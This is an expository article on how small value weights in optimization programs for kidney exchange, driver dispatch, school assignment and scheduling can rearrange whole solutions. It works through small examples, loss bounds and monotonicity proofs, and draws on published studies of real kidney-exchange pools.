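# How small value weights change whole solutions in matching, routing and scheduling

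## What is a value weight, and what does it act on?

Combinatorial optimization is the branch of mathematics and computing that deals with picking the best combination from a finite but usually enormous set of possibilities. Hospitals use it to arrange kidney exchanges, ride-hailing companies use it to send drivers to passengers, and school districts use it to plan timetables and bus routes. The people in charge often have goals besides the most transplants or the shortest total drive, such as favouring children, patients who have waited for years, or drivers who have had a bad day. A common way to pursue these goals is to add a number, called a value weight, to the score the program gives certain options, or to multiply the score by that number.

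Its effect depends on everything else in the problem, and four kidney patients are enough to show how.

### Four patients and five possible gifts

In a kidney exchange, each patient has a willing but medically incompatible donor, and the pairs trade donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) works through an example with four pairs, W, X, Y and Z, and gives their blood types. Five donations are possible. W's donor can give to the patient in X or Z, X's donor can give to the patient in Y, and the donors in Y and Z can each give to the patient in W.

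Each possible gift is an edge with a weight, which for now is 1 because each gift is one transplant. A donor gives only if his or her own patient receives, so the gifts have to form closed loops. The two possible loops are W–X–Y, which yields three transplants, and W–Z, which yields two. Both need W's donor, who has one kidney to spare, so only one loop can go ahead. A program that maximizes transplants picks W–X–Y, and Z's patient goes without. The program can only compare whole solutions, so it rejects a sound match between W and Z because accepting it would leave the patients in X and Y without transplants.

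Written out, this is an integer program. Let *x*₁ equal 1 if the three-way loop goes ahead and 0 if it does not, and let *x*₂ do the same for the two-way loop. The program maximizes 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, which is the objective, subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 1, which is the constraint that W's donor imposes. A real exchange has one variable *x*_c for every permitted loop *c*, a loop weight *w*_c that sums the weights of its edges, and one constraint per pair:

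maximize Σ *w*_c *x*_c, subject to Σ *x*_c ≤ 1 over all loops that contain any given pair.

The variables must be integers because a kidney cannot be divided between patients, and this restriction makes the problem hard. Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, that the problem becomes NP-hard (no known method is fast on every instance) once a programme caps its loops at three pairs or some larger fixed number. Most exact methods therefore use general-purpose software to solve the integer program.

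Other problems fit the same form. In matching, an edge joins two participants, such as a driver and a rider, and each participant can appear in only one chosen edge. In routing, an edge is a leg between two stops, its weight is the travel time, and the constraints require that every stop is visited and no vehicle exceeds its capacity. In scheduling, an edge joins a job to a time slot, and each room, bus or machine can handle only one job at a time.

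Real weights are seldom all equal to 1. *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014) reports that the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which runs a nationwide American exchange, uses a points system set by a committee of doctors and policymakers. The points reflect factors such as which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ. According to Freedman and colleagues, the process by which committees set these weights is often opaque and ad hoc. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) lists biological properties and time already spent waiting among the usual factors. Each edge's weight therefore combines medical benefit, administrative history and ethical judgement in a single number, and the solver cannot separate them.

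### Four ways to write in a value

Now suppose Z's patient is highly sensitized, meaning their antibodies rule out most donor kidneys, and that the exchange wants to help such patients.

**A weight in the objective.** Dickerson and colleagues multiply the weight of every edge that ends in a highly sensitized patient by 1 + β. The loop W–Z is then worth 2 + β, while W–X–Y is still worth 3. W–X–Y remains the best solution at β = 0.5 and at β = 0.99, but at β = 1.01 W–Z becomes the best, and the patients in X and Y lose their transplants. The value β = 1 is a breakpoint, a value of the weight at which the best solution switches. A weight of this sort sets how many ordinary transplants one favoured transplant is worth, and whoever chooses it should be ready to defend that exchange rate.

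**A hard constraint.** The same authors also express this value as a rule that the solution must include at least a fraction α of the highly sensitized patients in the pool. The rule adds one line to the integer program. With α = 1 in the four-pair pool, Z's patient gets a kidney even if the competing loop holds thirty people. If α is higher than the pool allows, the program has no solution. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) favours putting equity in the objective, where it has to be balanced against total benefit, and using constraints for limits on resources. Dickerson and colleagues give a computational rather than ethical reason to prefer weights in kidney exchange. A constraint on the whole matching breaks the shortcut that the most scalable solvers relied on, whereas changing edge weights before the solver starts does not.

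Freedman and colleagues used value weights only to break ties. They asked 289 people to choose repeatedly which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, and turned the answers into a score for each type of patient. Nobody had compared one patient with two, so they thought it wrong to use the scores for that kind of choice. Their program therefore runs twice. The first run gives every transplant a weight of 1 and records the largest possible number of patients, *Q*. The second run maximizes the total survey score while keeping at least *Q* patients in the solution. This never helps Z in the four-pair pool, because three transplants always beat two. It matters in a pool of three pairs, K, L and M, where L can swap with K or with M. Either swap gives two patients kidneys, so the scores determine whether K or M is included.

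If the tie is left alone, the solver's inner workings determine which solution comes out. That choice is not neutral. Barkel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Demeulemeester and others showing that solvers do not return equally good solutions with equal probability.

Weights can also work as a tie-breaking rule. If every transplant counts for 1 and the bonuses in any solution add up to less than 1, bonuses can never make up for a lost transplant, so they only decide between solutions with the same number of transplants. *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* (2017) chooses edge weights in this way to combine a ranked list of goals into one objective. The Spanish programme, as Barkel and colleagues describe it, instead handles its goals in separate steps. It first maximizes transplants, then the number of distinct exchanges, then the number of spare links that could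 rescue an exchange if part of it fell through. Total weight comes last, so it only decides between solutions that tie on all three earlier goals.

School districts mostly use a **priority** or a **reserve**. A priority is a student's position in a school's ranking of applicants, and a reserve is a set of places for which a named group has priority. Both serve the same purpose as a value weight, but they are used in a different kind of procedure.

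### Why a school priority is only a counterpart of a weight

Many districts assign places by deferred acceptance. Students apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally holds its highest-priority applicants up to capacity and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice, where they may displace someone else. This repeats until no rejected student has anywhere left to apply. Che, Grenet and He (2025) stress in *Allocating Students to Schools* that the priorities are best read as the school system's policy objectives, based on factors such as siblings, distance from home and test scores. With a reserve, a school first takes members of the named group up to the reserved number, then fills its other places from everyone. If too few of the group apply, other students can have the reserved places, which a strict quota would not allow.

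No step in this procedure calculates a sum. In a small example from Che and colleagues, three schools, A, B and C, have one place each. Student 1 prefers B, then A. Students 2 and 3 prefer A, then B. All three students put C last. School A ranks the students 1, 3, 2, and school B ranks them 2, 1, 3.

Student 1 applies to B, and students 2 and 3 apply to A, which keeps student 3. Student 2 then applies to B and displaces student 1. Student 1 applies to A and displaces student 3, who is rejected by B and ends up at C. Students 1 and 2 are now each at the other's first choice. If they traded places, student 3 would be no worse off, and any positively weighted sum of student satisfaction would go up. Deferred acceptance rules out the trade because student 3 outranks student 2 at A and would have grounds for complaint.

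If school A instead ranked student 2 above student 3, with everything else the same, students 1 and 2 would both get their first choices right away, and student 3 would still end up at C. Student 3's higher priority at A therefore kept two other students from their first choices without helping student 3.

*Optimal Incentive-Compatible Assignments with Endogenous School Priorities* (Echenique and Pereyra, 2026) shows that even with well-chosen priorities, the procedure rarely maximizes what a district cares about. The paper studies deferred acceptance with a separate lottery at each school, where each lottery admits some applicants and turns others away. Among schemes that give students no reason to misreport their preferences, this one is best for the district only if the value of filling a place at a given school doesn't depend on the preferences of the student who gets it. It is therefore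 not the best scheme for a district that wants as many first-choice placements as possible.

Some proposals bring optimization or numerical weights into school choice. *School Choice as a One-Sided Matching Problem* (2013) drops deferred acceptance and treats school assignment as an ordinary optimization problem. *School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments* (2026) considers schools that rank applicants by a weighted average of several scores, so the priority order depends on the weights. Changing a weight still has no effect until it reverses the order of two students.

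### Three measures

To judge what an edit did, it helps to keep three quantities apart.

The loss in the original objective has an established name, the price of fairness, which Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, trace to a 2011 paper by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis. If *u* is the original objective, *M*\* the best solution under it, and *M*_f the solution after the edit, then

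price of fairness = (*u*(*M*\*) − *u*(*M*_f)) / *u*(*M*\*).

When the loop through Z is chosen in the four-pair pool, this is (3 − 2)/3, or one third. The calculation has to use the original weights, because under the edited objective, with β at 1.01, the new solution scores 3.01 against 3 and looks like an improvement.

Published figures are not always comparable. *On the Price of Fairness of Allocating Contiguous Blocks* (2022) divides the best welfare by the best fair welfare, so no loss is reported as 1 and a loss of one third as 1.5. Theorists also tend to report the worst case over all possible instances, as *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) does, and those losses can be very large. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) proves that multiplying favoured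 edges by 1 + γ can lose a fraction γ/(γ + 1) of all transplants when there is no limit on the length of an exchange. This follows from the exchange rate the weight sets. If one favoured transplant counts for ten ordinary ones, the best weighted solution in some conceivable pool will give up ten to get one. Losses in real pools can be smaller. When Dickerson and colleagues applied their strictest rule to 73 actual UNOS match runs, about half showed no loss.

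The gain for the favoured group is the change in how many of its members are served, expressed as a count or a rate. In the four-pair pool, the count rises from zero to one.

The share reassigned is the fraction of participants whose assignment differs before and after the edit. In the four-pair pool, all four are reassigned if we count W, whose patient gets a kidney in both solutions but from different donors. Whether W should count is debatable. The patient receives a different organ, and a hospital has a different operation to plan.

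These quantities can come apart completely. Take the pool of three again, with a tie-breaking rule that favours M:

| | Exchange | Left waiting | Transplants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | K with L | M | 2 |
| After | L with M | K | 2 |

The price of fairness is zero, the favoured patient gains everything, and all three assignments have changed. Five-year simulations by Freedman and colleagues show a similar effect at scale. About 61.7 percent of pairs matched with or without the tie-breaking scores, but with the scores the most favoured type of patient matched nearly twice as often as the least favoured.

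The total value can also fall sharply when only a few people's outcomes change. Suppose one organ is worth 10 to one patient and 1 to another, while ten other patients have matches worth 1 each. A rule that sends the organ to the second patient instead of the first cuts the total from 20 to 11, a loss of 45 percent, but changes the outcome for only two of the twelve patients.

The share reassigned is the hardest of these numbers to find in published work. Dickerson and colleagues report the loss and the number of sensitized patients matched, and Freedman and colleagues report match rates by type of patient. Neither paper reports how many individual patients would have had a different outcome.

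## Why can one small weight rearrange a whole solution?

In the four-pair kidney pool, the solution changed only once one favoured transplant counted as much as two ordinary ones. Much smaller weights can change the assignments of many more people, and the simplest case is a ring.

### A ring of five drivers

Five drivers and five riders alternate around a circular road, so each driver has a rider on either side. Driver D1 can stay with rider R1 or shift to R2, D2 can stay with R2 or shift to R3, and so on up to D5, who can stay with R5 or shift to R1. Every pairing is worth 10 to the company except D1–R1, which is worth 10.1.

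There are only two ways to serve everyone. If D1 shifts to R2, then D2 has to shift to R3, D3 to R4, and so on around the ring until D5 takes R1. So either all five stay, for a total of 50.1, or all five shift, for a total of 50.0, and the program picks "all stay".

Now suppose R4 uses a wheelchair and D3's car has a ramp, so the company adds a bonus of 0.2 to the pairing D3–R4.

| | Original objective | With the bonus |
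|---|---|---|
| All stay | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| All shift | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| Only D3 shifts; D4 and R3 go without | 40.1 | 40.3 |

The program selects "All shift", which gives all five drivers a different rider. The original objective falls by 0.1, a price of fairness of 0.2 percent. If the program instead gave R4 the car with the ramp and left the others alone, a driver and a rider would be unmatched and the objective would fall by about 10, as the last row of the table shows.

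The same thing happens in a ring of any size. With a thousand drivers, "all stay" is worth 10,000.1 and "all shift" is worth 10,000, so the same bonus of 0.2 reassigns every driver. The loss is still 0.1, or 0.001% of the total.

Yoshida and Zhou (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Maximum Matching Problem*, use a ring to make a similar point about deletions. They measure an algorithm's sensitivity by the number of edges that can enter or leave its solution when one edge is deleted from the problem. A ring with an even number of participants has two maximum matchings with no edge in common. If any edge of the current matching is deleted, an algorithm that always returns a maximum matching has to switch to the other one, so its sensitivity grows in proportion to the size of the ring.

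Rings are extreme because everyone in them has only two options. Suppose D4 can also reach R3, in a pairing worth 9.95. Then D3 and D4 can trade riders while the other three drivers keep theirs. That solution is worth 50.05 under the original weights and 50.25 with the bonus, so it beats "all shift". With this one extra option, two drivers change instead of five, and the loss drops to 0.05.

### Breakpoints

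With a bonus of size λ, "all shift" scores 50.0 + λ, while "all stay" scores 50.1 regardless of λ. The two scores cross at λ = 0.1, which is the breakpoint.

The same picture holds for any problem with finitely many solutions. If *u*(*M*) is the original value of a solution *M*, and *f*(*M*) is the amount of the favoured thing that *M* contains, the edited score is *u*(*M*) + λ*f*(*M*), a straight line in λ. The best achievable score is

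*V*(λ) = max over *M* of [*u*(*M*) + λ*f*(*M*)].

The maximum of a set of straight lines is a continuous curve made of straight pieces, and its slope increases at each bend. One solution stays best along each piece, and another takes over at each bend, or breakpoint. Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems*, note that the weights at which a given solution is best, if there are any, form a single closed interval. A solution that stops being best as the weight rises therefore never becomes best again.

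So the best score changes smoothly even when the solution changes abruptly. As λ goes from 0.0999 to 0.1001, the best score in the ring rises from 50.1 to 50.1001, and every driver gets a new rider. Someone who monitored only the total score would not notice the reassignment.

One might blame the jump on the fact that riders and kidneys are indivisible, but it also occurs in problems that allow fractions. Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*, give an example with two continuous quantities. As the cost parameter moves from −7.1 to just past −7, the best cost changes by about 0.1, while the best choice of the first quantity drops from 3 to 0. The optimum sits at a corner of the region of permitted solutions, and when the costs tilt far enough it moves to another corner, which may be a long way off.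 (Accepting solutions a hair short of the best restores continuity in linear programs, as the same authors prove.)

For routing, *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems* (Kumabe and Yoshida, 2023) gives the example of two separate roads of almost equal length between the same two points. If one stretch of the shorter road becomes slightly longer, the best route switches entirely to the other road.

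If every favoured edge gets the same bonus λ, *f*(*M*) is the number of favoured edges in the solution. This whole number rises by at least one at each breakpoint, so a plan that can include at most 40 favoured patients has at most 40 breakpoints. This argument fails when λ scales a list of unequal bonuses. Nemesch and colleagues cite earlier proofs that assignment and shortest-path problems can then have super-polynomially many breakpoints, meaning that the number outgrows every fixed power of the problem's size. Solving such a problem at one value of λ is easy, but in the worst case there are too many breakpoints to list.

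### How the change travels

In a matching problem, the pairs that differ between the old and new matchings form separate chains in which old and new pairs alternate. This happens because each participant has at most one old partner and one new one. The chains are called alternating paths if they are open and alternating cycles if they are closed.

In the ring of drivers, the only alternating cycle passes through all ten people. In the three-pair kidney pool, where L could swap with K or with M, the change runs along the path K–L–M. K, at one end, loses a transplant, and M, at the other, gains one. If both ends of an alternating path start out unmatched, switching along it adds one match to the total. Such a path is called augmenting, and many matching algorithms work by looking for these paths.

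Apart from ties, every chain that changes passes through an edited edge. If a chain contains no edited edge, its weights are the same before and after the edit. Its new pairs cannot have a higher total weight than its old pairs, because switching this chain alone would then have improved the old matching, which was already the best under the old weights. By the same reasoning, its old pairs cannot have a higher total than its new pairs, because the new matching is the best under the new weights. The two totals must therefore be equal, so the chain can change only if there is a tie.

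A bonus on one edge can therefore set off only one chain, though that chain may run through the whole graph. Its length depends on how soon the displaced people find an acceptable alternative, which is why the extra pairing between D4 and R3 made so much difference.

The argument holds only if each chain can be switched independently of the others, which not every problem allows. In a kidney exchange with a cap on loop length, switching one chain could leave a loop that is too long. In a delivery tour, switching some of the legs could split the tour into two separate circuits. In such problems, changing one weight can change several parts of the solution at once.

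### When solutions tie

If D1–R1 were worth 10 like every other pairing, both solutions would score 50 and the breakpoint would be zero. Any positive bonus on a shift edge, even a millionth, would then determine all five drivers' assignments.

Exact ties come from coarse weights. When the stops on a tour lie at random positions in a continuous space, the shortest tour is unique with probability one, as Chatterjee and Ray (2024) note in *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations*. By contrast, an exchange that counts every transplant as 1 can have a great many equally good solutions, which is why the survey scores of Freedman and colleagues could matter so much even though they only broke ties.

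In such an exchange, bonuses that add up to less than one transplant only break ties. In other problems, bonuses only break ties if they add up to less than the gap between the best original total and the next-best one. The price of fairness is then exactly zero, but anywhere from no one to everyone can be reassigned.

### How much the original objective can lose

Two bounds hold for any problem in which a program maximizes a sum of weights exactly, whether it matches, routes or schedules.

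Suppose an edit changes the edge weights from *w* to *w*′, and let *d* be the sum of the absolute changes. Write *u* and *u*′ for the totals under the old and new weights, *M*\* for the old best solution and *M*_f for the new one. Then

*u*(*M*\*) − *u*(*M*_f) = [*u*(*M*\*) − *u*′(*M*\*)] + [*u*′(*M*\*) − *u*′(*M*_f)] + [*u*′(*M*_f) − *u*(*M*_f)].

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because *M*_f is the best solution under the new weights. The outer brackets contain only weight changes. If an edge is in both solutions, its change appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every other edge's change appears at most once, so the loss is at most *d*.

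In the ring, *d* is 0.2 and the loss is 0.1. With a bonus of 0.1001, the loss would still be 0.1, so the bound is nearly exact in that case. The proof also gives a tighter bound for edits that only add bonuses. The loss cannot exceed the total bonus on edges in the new solution but not the old one. If a company put a bonus of 0.2 on ten thousand possible pairings and only thirty of them newly entered the plan, the loss would be at most 6.

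The other bound is for multipliers. Suppose all weights are nonnegative and the program multiplies the favoured ones by 1 + *b*. Let *F*(*M*) be the original weight of the favoured edges in a solution and *O*(*M*) the weight of the others, so that *u* = *F* + *O*. Then

(1 + *b*)*u*(*M*_f) ≥ (1 + *b*)*F*(*M*_f) + *O*(*M*_f) ≥ (1 + *b*)*F*(*M*\*) + *O*(*M*\*) ≥ *u*(*M*\*).

The first step multiplies the ordinary edges too, which cannot lower the total. The second holds because *M*_f is the best solution under the edited weights, and the third removes the multiplier. Dividing through, *u*(*M*_f) is at least *u*(*M*\*)/(1 + *b*), so the fraction lost is at most

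1 − 1/(1 + *b*) = *b*/(1 + *b*).

McElfresh and Dickerson showed that a kidney pool can actually lose this same fraction when exchanges can be any length. A 10 percent boost can lower the original objective by at most 9.1 percent, a doubling by at most half, and a tenfold weight by at most 90 percent. In the four-pair pool, a multiplier just above 2 reduced the number of transplants by a third, compared with a maximum possible loss of about half.

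Either bound may be tighter. A bonus of 0.2 on an edge worth 10 is a 2 percent boost. In the ring, the multiplier bound on the resulting loss is 0.98, while the additive bound is only 0.2. When the edit boosts thousands of edges that all enter the plan, the additive bound may be useless, but the multiplier bound is unaffected.

Both bounds limit how much a small edit can reduce the total that the program maximizes, but neither limits how many people move.

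### Why the favoured quantity cannot fall

A short proof shows that, in a single run of an exact optimizer, adding a weight that favours something never reduces how much of it the solution contains.

Let *M*\* be the best solution under *u* and *M*_f the best under *u* + λ*f*, with λ above zero. Each is at least as good as the other under its own objective:

*u*(*M*\*) ≥ *u*(*M*_f)

*u*(*M*_f) + λ*f*(*M*_f) ≥ *u*(*M*\*) + λ*f*(*M*\*).

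Adding the two lines, cancelling the *u* terms and dividing by λ gives *f*(*M*_f) ≥ *f*(*M*\*). The same argument applies when comparing a smaller λ with a larger one, so as the weight rises, the favoured quantity never falls and the original objective never improves. The argument holds however the solver breaks ties.

The theorem guarantees only that adding bonuses won't lower the total bonus collected, so a group that receives a bonus can still lose places. Suppose a program gives each child a bonus of 0.1 and each dialysis patient a bonus of 0.3. Before bonuses, a plan that serves two children is worth 20.1, and a plan that serves one dialysis patient and one ordinary patient is worth 20.05. With bonuses, the plans score 20.3 and 20.35, so the program switches to the second plan. Both children lose their places even though their weights went up, while the total bonus collected rises from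 0.2 to 0.3, consistent with the theorem.

### Where the guarantees end

When a program runs repeatedly, each solution changes the next problem it has to solve. Suppose a company with one driver favours hospital patients. At noon the driver can take an ordinary passenger, worth 10, to the hospital, or a patient, worth 9.9, from the hospital to a distant suburb. Without a bonus for patients, the driver goes to the hospital and spends the afternoon driving two patients home. With a bonus of 0.2, the driver takes the noon patient to the suburb and finds no patients there for the rest of the day. The theorem held in each run, but the day's count of patients fell from two to one. The guarantee would cover the whole day if the program optimized it as a single problem, but the program would then have to know in advance who was going to call.

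Solvers for large integer programs often stop once their answer is provably within some small amount *e* of the best. With that slack, the proof allows the favoured quantity to fall by up to 2*e*/λ, so the guarantee weakens as the weight shrinks. On an objective of 10,000 with a tolerance of 0.01 percent, *e* is 1, so a bonus of 0.2 per favoured person could in principle leave ten fewer of them served. The additive loss bound is less affected, growing only from *d* to *d* + *e*.

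Some approximation methods fail more systematically. This matters in auction design because a bidder who raises a bid should never lose an item as a result. Briest, Krysta and Vöcking (2011), in *Approximation Techniques for Utilitarian Mechanism Design*, report that most known approximation techniques lack the monotonicity properties this requires. One example is the textbook scheme for the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. The scheme rounds the values to a coarse scale and then solves the rounded problem exactly. *Complex-Demand Knapsack Problems and Incentives in AC Power Systems* (2012) attributes the failure to the scale, which depends on the largest value in the problem.

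Rounding can push a job off a schedule when its weight goes up. Suppose a workshop has 12 hours and five jobs. The favoured job takes 8 hours and is worth 10. Two short jobs take 2 hours each and are worth 2 each. Two medium jobs take 6 hours each and are worth 7.5 and 6.5. The rounding scheme divides every value by a tenth of the largest and rounds down. At first the divisor is 1, so the favoured job and the two short ones score 10 + 2 + 2 = 14, the medium pair scores 7 + 6 = 13, and the scheme schedules the favoured job. Now add a bonus of 0.1 to the favoured job. The divisor becomes 1.01, and each short job, at 1.98, rounds down to 1. The first group now scores 12 and the medium pair still scores 13, so the scheme drops the favoured job. An exact solver would have kept it, because the first group is actually worth 14.1 and the medium pair 14.

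Both proofs compare totals, so they don't apply to procedures that don't optimize a total. One example is deferred acceptance, where a school priority can even harm the students who receive it. Another is a dispatcher who always makes the cheapest remaining match. Suppose D1 can reach R1 at a cost of 1.02 or R2 at 1.01, and D2 can reach R1 at 1.03 or R2 at 100. The dispatcher pairs D1 with R2 and then D2 with R1, for a total of 2.04. A discount of 0.02 on D1–R1 lowers its cost to 1.00, so the dispatcher makes that match first and leaves D2 with R2 at a cost of 100. The discount therefore raises the total by nearly 99. With an exact minimizer, the additive bound limits the increase to 0.02.

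*Mean field stable matchings* (Ahlberg, Deijfen and Sfragara, 2024) analyses this cheapest-first rule on large random problems. When both partners share the same cost, the rule produces the only stable matching, meaning that no two people would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Redrawing a small random fraction of the costs and rerunning the rule leaves most pairs intact, but with high probability it breaks up all of the most expensive few, so the people who were already worst served are affected most. The total cost after the change is almost uncorrelated with the total before, because the last few matches account for most of its randomness.

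**Measures outside the objective can get worse.** Suppose a kidney programme doubles the weight of every edge to a child. One plan serves two children, with weights of 4 each, and some adults with a total weight of 3. Another serves a single child with a weight of 10. The first plan wins by 11 to 10 under the original weights, and the second by 20 to 19 after the doubling. The total weight of children's edges, which is the quantity in the objective, rises from 8 to 10 at the original weights, as guaranteed, but the number of children who receive a kidney falls from two to one. Waiting times, travel for people outside the favoured group and the share reassigned also have no guarantee unless somebody writes them into the objective.

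### Near-optimal solutions in large random problems

In the ring, a completely different solution was almost as good as the best one. Whether real problems resemble the ring depends on how much their near-optimal solutions differ. Mathematicians and physicists have studied this for problems with random weights.

In *Scaling and Universality in Continuous Length Combinatorial Optimization*, Aldous and Percus ask how little length must be added to change a given share of the best solution. For random matching and for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of points), they find that the extra length per participant, ε, grows as δ³, where δ is the share of edges that differ. To get this, they add a small penalty to every edge of the best solution, solve again, and compare the new solution's edges and length with the original's. In random matching, where the average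 pair has a length of about 1.64, re-pairing 11 percent of the participants adds about 0.004 to that average, or 0.25 percent. Re-pairing 34 percent adds about 0.089, or 5 percent.

The extra length grows as δ³ for a matching or a tour, but as δ² for the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects a set of points, because such a network can change by many separate swaps of one link for another. When δ is small, δ³ is far smaller than δ², so a modest rearrangement of a matching or a tour adds very little length. Aldous and Percus found the same cubic pattern for points in space. They computed exact best tours through 512 random points in two, three and four dimensions and measured exponents between 2.94 and 3.24.

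The cubic cost also determines how many edges a given penalty changes. Each changed edge avoids a penalty of λ, so the program keeps changing edges until the next change would add more than λ to the cost. If changing a share δ of the edges costs *c*δ³, the program stops when 3*c*δ² = λ, so δ grows as the square root of λ. A penalty one hundredth as large therefore still changes a tenth as many edges. Pagnani, Parisi and Ratiéville found both the cubic cost and the square-root growth in random matching (*Near optimal configurations in mean field disordered systems*), and their calculation agreed with 4,000 instances that they solved exactly.

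Still, a penalty on every edge in use is about as disruptive as an edit can be, and most value weights touch fewer edges. If an edit's changes average 0.001 per pair, the additive bound limits the loss to 0.001 per pair. Aldous and Percus put *c* at about 2.3 for matching, so the share reassigned is at most the cube root of 0.001/2.3, or about 8 percent. With a bonus on one edge, the average change shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. The largest share the bonus can move therefore also shrinks towards zero in a random matching, unlike in the ring.

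A small share can still be a lot of people. Pagnani and colleagues cite numerical work on the shortest alternatives to the best matching of *N* points. These alternatives re-pair roughly 1/√*N* of the points and add roughly 1/√*N* of the distance between neighbours to the total length. Among 10,000 participants, on the order of a hundred would be re-paired, and the total length would grow by about a hundredth of the distance between neighbours.

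A theorem that David Aldous proved in 2001 for random assignment with exponentially distributed costs underlies these results. Any assignment that differs from the best in more than a given share of its pairs costs more by at least a fixed amount, however large the problem becomes. Near-optimal assignments must therefore resemble the best one. According to Chatterjee and Ray, the same property holds for minimum spanning trees but is still a conjecture for tours on a map. Physicists often assume a related property called replica symmetry, which means that any two randomly drawn near-optimal solutions overlap to about the same degree. *Random optimization problems at fixed temperatures* (2024) notes that replica symmetry had been proved mathematically in only one case, minimal matching with a particular distribution of weights.

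For tours, Chatterjee and Ray prove a weaker result about single changes. Suppose *n* points are placed at random, one of them is moved to a new random place, and the shortest tour is found again. Doing this for each point in turn gives *n* new tours. Nearly all of them lie close to one of a limited number of tours, and that number does not grow with *n*. The theorem leaves open whether these few tours resemble each other.

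By contrast, when the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, there are with high probability many assignments that differ greatly from one another but have totals within a tiny fraction of the best (Mordant and Segers, 2020, *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field*). This is likely because each worker in a large problem has several tasks worth almost as much as the best one, so switching tasks lowers the total by only a small fraction. These near-best assignments are still rare among all possible assignments.

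Finding one path across a grid is another exception. Aldous and Percus consider trips from corner to corner of a grid where each street has a random travel time. Some routes are nearly as fast as the best one but share almost no streets with it. The same small weight may therefore affect a dispatcher's assignment of many drivers very differently from a navigation program's plan for a single trip, even if both optimize exactly.

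## What did patient priorities do in kidney exchange?

Researchers can directly test what a value weight does in kidney exchange. They take the pool from a past match run, change the weights, solve the problem again, and count the patients who gain or lose a transplant. They have done this with hundreds of real pools and many simulated ones.

### Loops, chains and the cost of one patient

The four-pair pool contained only closed loops, but real exchanges also use chains. A chain starts with a non-directed donor, someone who offers a kidney without being paired with a patient. The kidney goes to a patient whose own willing donor then gives to the next patient, and so on.

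Surgeons carry out all the transplants in a loop at the same time. Otherwise a donor whose partner already had a kidney could back out, and another pair would have given a kidney without getting one. In a chain, every pair receives before it gives, so a donor who backs out ends the chain but leaves nobody worse off than before. Exchanges therefore cap loops at a few pairs (three at UNOS) and let chains run much longer. Researchers call the choice of the best set of loops and chains the clearing problem.

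Write *b* for the bonus, so that a transplant to a highly sensitized patient counts as 1 + *b* and any other transplant counts as 1. In the four-pair pool, the breakpoint was *b* = 1, where one patient came in and two dropped out. The general rule for pools of this kind is that the program switches to a solution with more sensitized patients when

*b* > (net number of transplants lost) / (number of sensitized patients gained).

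A bonus of 0.1 therefore reduces the number of transplants by one only if at least ten more sensitized patients get kidneys as a result. A bonus slightly above 2 will reduce it by two if just one more sensitized patient gets a kidney.

Chains can sacrifice far more transplants for one prioritized patient, though only at far higher weights. Suppose a non-directed donor can either start a chain of 20 ordinary patients or give to one sensitized patient whose own donor matches nobody. Once *b* passes 19, the single transplant has the higher total weight, and choosing it reduces the number of transplants by 95 percent.

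*Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* proves that, when exchanges use only loops of at most three pairs, including any patient who belongs to at least one possible loop reduces the total number of transplants by at most three. In the worst case, the patient's loop needs two other pairs, each already in a different three-way loop. Breaking both loops cancels six transplants, and the new loop adds three. If the bonus applies only to that patient, the breakpoint is therefore 0, 1, 2 or 3, and any bonus above 3 guarantees that the patient is included.

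The same researchers built 25 test pools from the records of the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, an American exchange programme. In about half the pools, every patient who belonged to a loop appeared in some solution that was at most one transplant short of the maximum.

### When priorities only break ties

Freedman and colleagues used their survey scores only to break ties, so the scores did not reduce the number of matches in any run. They were also unusually open about where their weights came from.

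The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient characteristics that an allocation policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty answers favoured considering age and 10 opposed it. Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, was next, with 53 for and 5 against, followed by general health unrelated to kidney disease, with 44 for and 9 against. Having dependants was far behind, with 18 for and 5 against. The researchers concede that mentioning age as an example in the instructions probably raised its count.

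The researchers gave each of the top three characteristics two values, which made eight patient profiles. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each of the 289 people in the main survey judged all 28 pairs of profiles. The profile of a young, healthy, light drinker was chosen in 94 percent of its comparisons, and that of an old, heavy drinker whose cancer was in remission was chosen in 6.4 percent.

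To turn these choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. It gives each profile *i* a score *p*_i such that

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *p*_i / (*p*_i + *p*_j).

With the top profile's score set to 1, the second profile scored 0.236 and the last 0.003. The model therefore predicts that 81 percent of people (1/1.236) would choose the top profile over the second. The scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another. As the researchers point out, they don't show that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

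The researchers ran their five-year simulation 20 times. Pairs joined and left the pool every day, the program ran daily, and half of the matches it proposed fell through before surgery. Without the scores, every profile had about the same match rate. The scores didn't change the overall rate, but they made the top profile's rate nearly twice the bottom one's.

Almost all of this effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, where the patient has type O, the donor has type AB, or both. A type O patient can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Low-scoring patients in these pairs lost many of their chances to high-scoring ones. Among all other pairs, match rates hardly changed, because there were enough possible matches for patients whatever their scores. A priority helps only where patients compete for the same kidney, so two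 patients with the same low score could have very different chances of a match, depending on the blood types in their pairs.

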